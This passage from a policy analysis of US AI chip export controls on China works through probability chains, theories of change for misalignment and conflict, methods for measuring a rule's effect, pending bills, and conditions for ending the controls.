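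The reduction in risk is the 6 percent multiplied by how much the extra time would lower the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 10 percent and the extra time would halve it, the controls lower the risk by 0.06 × 5, or 0.3 percentage points. Many people would consider about one chance in 330 of preventing a catastrophe well worth some lost chip sales.

### What the multiplication leaves out

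This calculation is easy to misuse because people tend to estimate each link separately, forgetting that each estimate should assume the earlier links hold. A government that enforces the controls strictly may also be more willing to slow down its own companies. In a hypothetical example, the government is equally likely to be serious or indifferent. If it is serious, the controls hold with probability 0.95 and someone uses the lead to slow down with probability 0.55. If it is indifferent, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3, but both links hold 28 percent of the time, rather than the 24 percent that multiplying the averages gives, and the chain's result rises from 6 to 7 percent.

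Long chains also look less likely to hold than short ones. Splitting a link in two and giving each half a chance of 80 percent lowers the result, even if nothing in the world has changed. A useful check is to ask the same person for the chance that the whole chain holds. If the answer is 20 percent and multiplying the links gives 6 percent, one of the estimates is wrong.

Most effects are also partial. If supporters hoped controls would lengthen the lead by 12 months and they lengthen it by only four, a yes-or-no link wrongly treats the gain as worthless. An alternative is to estimate how many months remain after each step. Controls without leaks would add perhaps eight months to the lead, near the middle of the earlier estimate. If leaks halve that and developers use a quarter of the remaining time for safety research, safety researchers get one extra month. It is then easier to judge whether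 that month is worth the controls' downsides.

Other pathways can raise the overall chance of success. The controls might also reduce the risk by giving defenders time to prepare or by making China more willing to negotiate. If a second pathway had a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the first, the chance that at least one worked would be just under 11 percent.

The harms need their own causal chain. Suppose the chips that China can't buy go to American developers (0.9), those chips bring a dangerous system forward (0.4), nobody slows down (0.7) and the early arrival causes a catastrophe that more time would have prevented (0.2). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5 percent chance of harm, which almost cancels the 6 percent chance of benefit if the two outcomes are equally important.

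The benefit chain requires someone to use the lead to slow down, and the harm chain requires that nobody does. Raising the chance that someone slows down from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore doubles the chance of benefit to 12 percent and also cuts the chance of harm to 3 percent. Better enforcement doesn't have this double effect, and it may even send more chips to American developers.

### A theory of change for conflict

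The conflict motive combines two aims, winning a war with China and avoiding one. For export controls to help win a war, only the first two links in the table below must hold, but for them to help avoid one, all five must hold.

| Link | Assumption | Indicator | Data source | Result that counts as failure | What policy should then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's armed forces get weaker AI | They can't take what they need from civilian companies | Age and ability of the models they use, failed tenders | Procurement records, intelligence | Their most important projects report no delay or loss of quality | Concentrate on frontier training and stop justifying limits on small purchases by military denial |
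| The military balance shifts | American forces adopt AI at least as fast as Chinese ones | Months from a model's release to military service | Pentagon records, Chinese procurement records | For two years running, China puts models of equal ability into service first | Spend on adoption and defences, since tighter controls can't cure slow adoption |
| Beijing notices | Chinese leaders can judge what AI would do in a battle | Beijing's estimate of its chances in a war | Intelligence, Chinese military journals | Analysts see no sign that the estimate has changed | Demonstrate defences openly and don't rely on the controls to deter |
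| Beijing prefers to wait | It doesn't expect its position to collapse | The chances and the access to chips that Beijing expects in five years | Intelligence, diplomacy, expert judgement | Analysts conclude that Beijing expects its chances to fall sharply | Stop tightening, strengthen Taiwan and say what would restore access |
| Retaliation stays bearable | China doesn't respond with something worse | Mineral shipments, state of the trade truce, use of the AI incident channel | Trade statistics, official statements | China cuts off a critical mineral for six months or closes the channel | Offer to suspend the newest rule in return, as in Busan |

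Because severe controls could push China into an early war, the largest possible lead can't be the target of anyone whose aim is peace.

This theory is harder to test than the one for misalignment. Outsiders can count chips and rank models, but only intelligence agencies have a chance of learning what Chinese leaders expect.

### Where the two theories disagree

The theories share their first steps and then recommend different things.

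| Question | To reduce misalignment | To win a war | To avoid a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead or extend it? | Spend it as AI approaches dangerous abilities | Extend it | Keep it below the level that looks decisive |
| Offer relief for verified limits on AI? | Yes, if the limits bind both countries | No, unless they cost China more | Yes, because relief gives Beijing a reason to wait |
| Speed up American AI development? | No | Yes, especially military adoption | Only for defences |
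| Prefer traceable US chips in China to untraceable Chinese ones? | Possibly, since inspectors could find them | No, if they add to China's total | Possibly, since trade gives both sides something to lose |

Barnett and Scher would place the first and last columns closer together. They compare a worldwide halt with a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. They rate the risks of loss of control and war as high under the national project and low under the halt, so on their ratings the main conflict is between people who want to win and everyone else.

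Preferring traceable chips makes sense only if American chips replace Chinese ones. During a shortage they don't, so inspectors would still face just as many chips they can't trace. A supporter of this trade could ask Beijing to retire or register one Chinese chip for each American one, though nothing suggests it would agree.

Easing export controls in exchange for verified limits depends on what inspectors can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter on the chip that counts its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, these meters would become common sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034, years after many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research.

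Simpler tools are ready. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that reads such signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A first agreement to ease export controls in return for limits could therefore cover rented chips in data centres outside China.

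Both theories support several policies that get less attention than chip sales. Both depend on a lead that theft of model weights would erase, so both support better security at American laboratories. Both also require regular, comparable measurements of compute and model ability. Location checks on exported chips, a working channel for reporting AI incidents and better tests of dangerous abilities fit either theory too. People who disagree about whether to use up the lead could fund all of these together.

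### Measuring the effect of a rule

Every indicator in the tables needs a counterfactual, because China's compute will probably grow in 2027 whatever BIS does. Evaluators can estimate the effect of a rule in four ways.

The simplest test is to look for a sudden change around a rule's date. The rental rule suits this method fairly well. BIS issued it on 16 November 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP, and it took effect only three days later. Evaluators should look for a second change in mid-February, when the grace period for existing data centres ends. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, reports BIS's explanation that it puts rules into force before public comment partly to prevent stockpiling. This practice also makes before-and-after comparisons cleaner.

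A rule's official dates can mislead a test of its effects. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect. Comparing outcomes before and after the May 2025 compliance date would have tested a largely unenforced rule.

A second method compares China with countries that the rule leaves alone, to remove changes that affect everyone. Suppose China's compute grew by 80 percent in the year before a rule and by 40 percent in the year after, while growth in a group of other countries slowed from 100 to 90 percent. The estimated effect is:

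*(40 − 80) − (90 − 100) = −30 percentage points*

Ten of the 40 points would have disappeared anyway, perhaps because of a memory shortage. The method assumes that without the rule, China and the comparison countries would have changed by the same amount, and that the rule didn't affect the comparison countries. The second assumption is doubtful for chips, because processors that China can't rent become available to customers in India or the Gulf. The rule then speeds up growth in the comparison countries, so the method overstates the rule's effect.

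Comparing restricted products with similar unrestricted ones can work better, as in the study of the 2007 military rule. The 2026 rule also has a threshold, at 12 million TPP per data centre, so evaluators could compare sites just above it with sites just below. If many operators stop at 11.9 million, the two groups are no longer comparable, but evaluators can use the size of the cluster to estimate how many are avoiding the rule.

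Evaluators also have to count all four sources of compute. Tang and Tran warned that tighter rules on rentals could push Chinese companies towards buying or smuggling chips. Evaluators who looked only at data centres in Malaysia might then mistake this shift for a fall in the companies' total compute.

Recording forecasts is a third method, and it can cover later steps in the causal chain. Forecasters would answer pairs of questions, such as how many months behind the best Chinese model will be in November 2027 if BIS enforces the rental rule strictly, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the answers is their estimate of the effect of strict enforcement. Only one of the two situations will occur, so only half the answers can be checked, but forecasters who do well on those deserve more trust on the rest.

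For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so overconfidence leads to much worse scores.

Tang and Tran cited an estimate of almost a million H200 sales to China. That estimate may have been accurate about what Washington would allow, but Beijing could still keep most of the chips out. Recording the forecast in a table with a column for assumptions would have made this harder to overlook.

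Expert judgement is the only evidence for some links, such as whether an extra year helps alignment or whether a lead provokes a war, because nobody can run the next decade twice. Evaluators can still collect opinions carefully by asking each expert separately for a range, showing everyone the others' reasons, letting them revise, and publishing the whole spread of answers. Questions with known answers help to identify experts whose ranges are too narrow. Evaluators should also list each expert's employer beside their answers, since some employers have money at stake.

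### What the government has evaluated

Almost three years ago, two senators asked GAO to study how well the October 2022 rule, as amended in 2023, was preventing China from acquiring certain advanced chips or learning to make them (Romney and Hassan, 2024). In December 2024 GAO reported on how BIS had written the rules and how companies were complying, but said it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". It analysed 145 public comments, interviewed companies and sorted the complaints into ten categories, including unclear rules and lost business.

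In 2025 GAO reviewed BIS's procedures for handling licence applications and recommended that BIS consult other agencies before removing conditions from a licence. The Congressional Research Service explains the rules and their history to members of Congress but doesn't make policy recommendations.

The most revealing review so far is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, out of almost 1.8 million exports of all kinds, or about one in 10,000. Of 642 checks from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open and 23 had never taken place, and BIS managers learned this only from the auditors. These checks are one of the few direct sources of evidence about diversion, so the gaps weaken both enforcement and any later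 estimate of how well the controls prevent it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also requires BIS to report to Congress each year on how the controls affect threats to national security and American technological leadership, but it sets no numerical target. Members sometimes have to push for basic information. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand records on the enforcement of the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

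Other institutions are unlikely to force BIS to justify its reasoning. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that BIS is largely exempt from the procedures that require most agencies to consult the public before issuing a rule, and that judges usually defer to the government on national security. He also says the link between slowing Chinese technology and improving American security "may be unclear", but he accepts the goals as given and asks only whether the controls meet them.

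Two bills from April 2026 would go further. One before the U.S. Congress, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, comes close to requiring a theory of change. It would have the State Department's intelligence bureau list every chip control on China and report each one's original purpose, its effects on Chinese AI, chipmaking and military power, and whether it has achieved its stated objective. BIS would help but would not be the sole evaluator of its own work. The report would be public, with a classified annex if necessary, and due within 360 days. However, the bill requires only one report, and many of the stated objectives are too vague for anyone to show that a control has failed to meet them.

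The other bill is the only one of these measures with a numerical goal. John Moolenaar's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, would create a presumption of denial for any sale that raised the AI hardware available to China and other countries of concern, including rented chips, above 5 percent of the American total. That limit corresponds to a compute gap of 20x. Even the largest current estimate of the gap, 16x, puts China at about 6 percent, so the presumption would apply from the start.

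The SCALE Act would also limit each exported chip to 110 percent of the performance of China's best mass-produced chip. A Chinese model would qualify as mass-produced only if its output could meet a quarter of yearly demand. With demand above 5 million chips in 2026, a single model would need an output of at least 1.25 million, while Huawei expected to make about 1.5 million chips of all kinds. If no model qualified, BIS would have to refuse every sale.

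Unlike any administration so far, the bill names both dependence and a large lead as aims and, through its 5 percent limit, puts the lead first. But the target covers only compute. By the earlier formula, a 20x compute gap should give a lead of about 16 months, yet the measured lead is less than half of what the formula gives for today's gap. The government could therefore meet the target and the US lead could still be well under a year.

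Neither bill is among the three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, according to Eastland. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race with China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The strategy could include targets, but victory can't be measured until someone defines it. Moylan's proposed amendment, *Report on Artificial Intelligence Power of China*, would separately require annual reports on China's advanced AI and its supply chains. These reports would provide useful data, but they would not show how much difference the controls had made.

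### Review dates and conditions for ending the controls

Gina Raimondo came closer than any other official to setting a deadline when she said, in a remark quoted by CSIS, that "a lot of" the government's vision would be achieved in five or six years. She said this around 2023, so that period ends in 2028 or 2029.

Three earlier dates would suit a review. Evaluators need to record their baseline and forecasts before the grace period ends in mid-February 2027. By November 2027, they would have a full year of results from the rental rule. By the end of 2028, they should know whether AI has begun to do most AI research. If it hasn't, they will need to reconsider the assumption that dangerous AI arrives before Chinese chips mature.

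A calendar should trigger the reviews, but their results should decide what happens to the rules. If the controls simply expired on a fixed date, Beijing could wait for it. These conditions would justify ending or suspending them:

- Chinese factories can meet most of the country's demand with chips about as good as the best American ones on offer. Controls on finished chips would then deny China very little, though controls on tools might still slow the next generation.
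- China and the United States have kept verified limits on frontier training for two years. The United States could restore access in steps, beginning with rentals.
- The same link has failed at two reviews in a row, even though the government tried the remedy in the table. Any goal that depends on that link would no longer count as a reason for the controls.
- Intelligence agencies conclude that Beijing expects a sharp fall in its military position and blames the controls. The government should then suspend the newest rule while it strengthens Taiwan's defences.

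When one link in a theory of change fails, that doesn't always remove every reason for the policy. If no American company or government ever uses the lead to work on safety, the misalignment case for the controls fails. Someone who wants military superiority would still have a reason to support them, but would have to defend them on that ground alone.

The bills now moving through Congress would make the controls harder to revise. The MATCH Act would write many controls on chipmaking tools into law, so no later president could remove them alone, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the result almost immutable. Under the Senate's AI Overwatch bill as introduced, the Commerce Department could not start changing the technical limits until 24 months after submitting its strategy, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. It would also have to give Congress 30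 days' notice and show that the changes would not harm national security. The SCALE Act requires a yearly review but doesn't require the government to loosen anything.

The one advantage of permanence is that Chinese and American companies can plan around a law more easily than around a policy that changes with each summit. Congress could keep most of that advantage by including in the law the conditions for changing the controls.

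### Whether a published test would help China evade it

Evaluators can publish a test's goal, thresholds and verdict while keeping its sources secret. Officials could object that a public test shows China how to beat the controls, and some details would do that. If BIS named the resellers it was watching or explained how it estimates smuggling, smugglers would change their routes. The public version of the inspector general's June audit similarly leaves out sensitive enforcement details, at BIS's request, but includes the number of missed checks.

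China would learn little from the thresholds themselves. Beijing knows better than Washington how many chips China has, and exporters already need to know the exact technical limits to obey them. Evasion mostly exploits those limits. Members of a working group convened for Tang and Tran's institute noted that a customer might split one large job across about ten clusters, so a monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth the size of the job officials want to catch. Publishing a target for the national total doesn't make splitting jobs this way easier.

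A more serious problem is that the indicators could be manipulated. A Chinese laboratory could hold back its best model to make the controls look successful, or train for a published benchmark to make them look useless. The Chinese government might prefer either, depending on whether it feared stricter rules or wanted to discourage American supporters of the controls. CAISI's programming test partly avoids this problem because it is unpublished. Evaluators could protect other sensitive indicators by depositing the questions and thresholds with GAO and the relevant committees, and publishing them only after the review.

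If the written theory of change were kept fully secret, officials could quietly change the goal after seeing the results. An offer to ease the controls in return for verified limits also works only if Beijing knows the terms.
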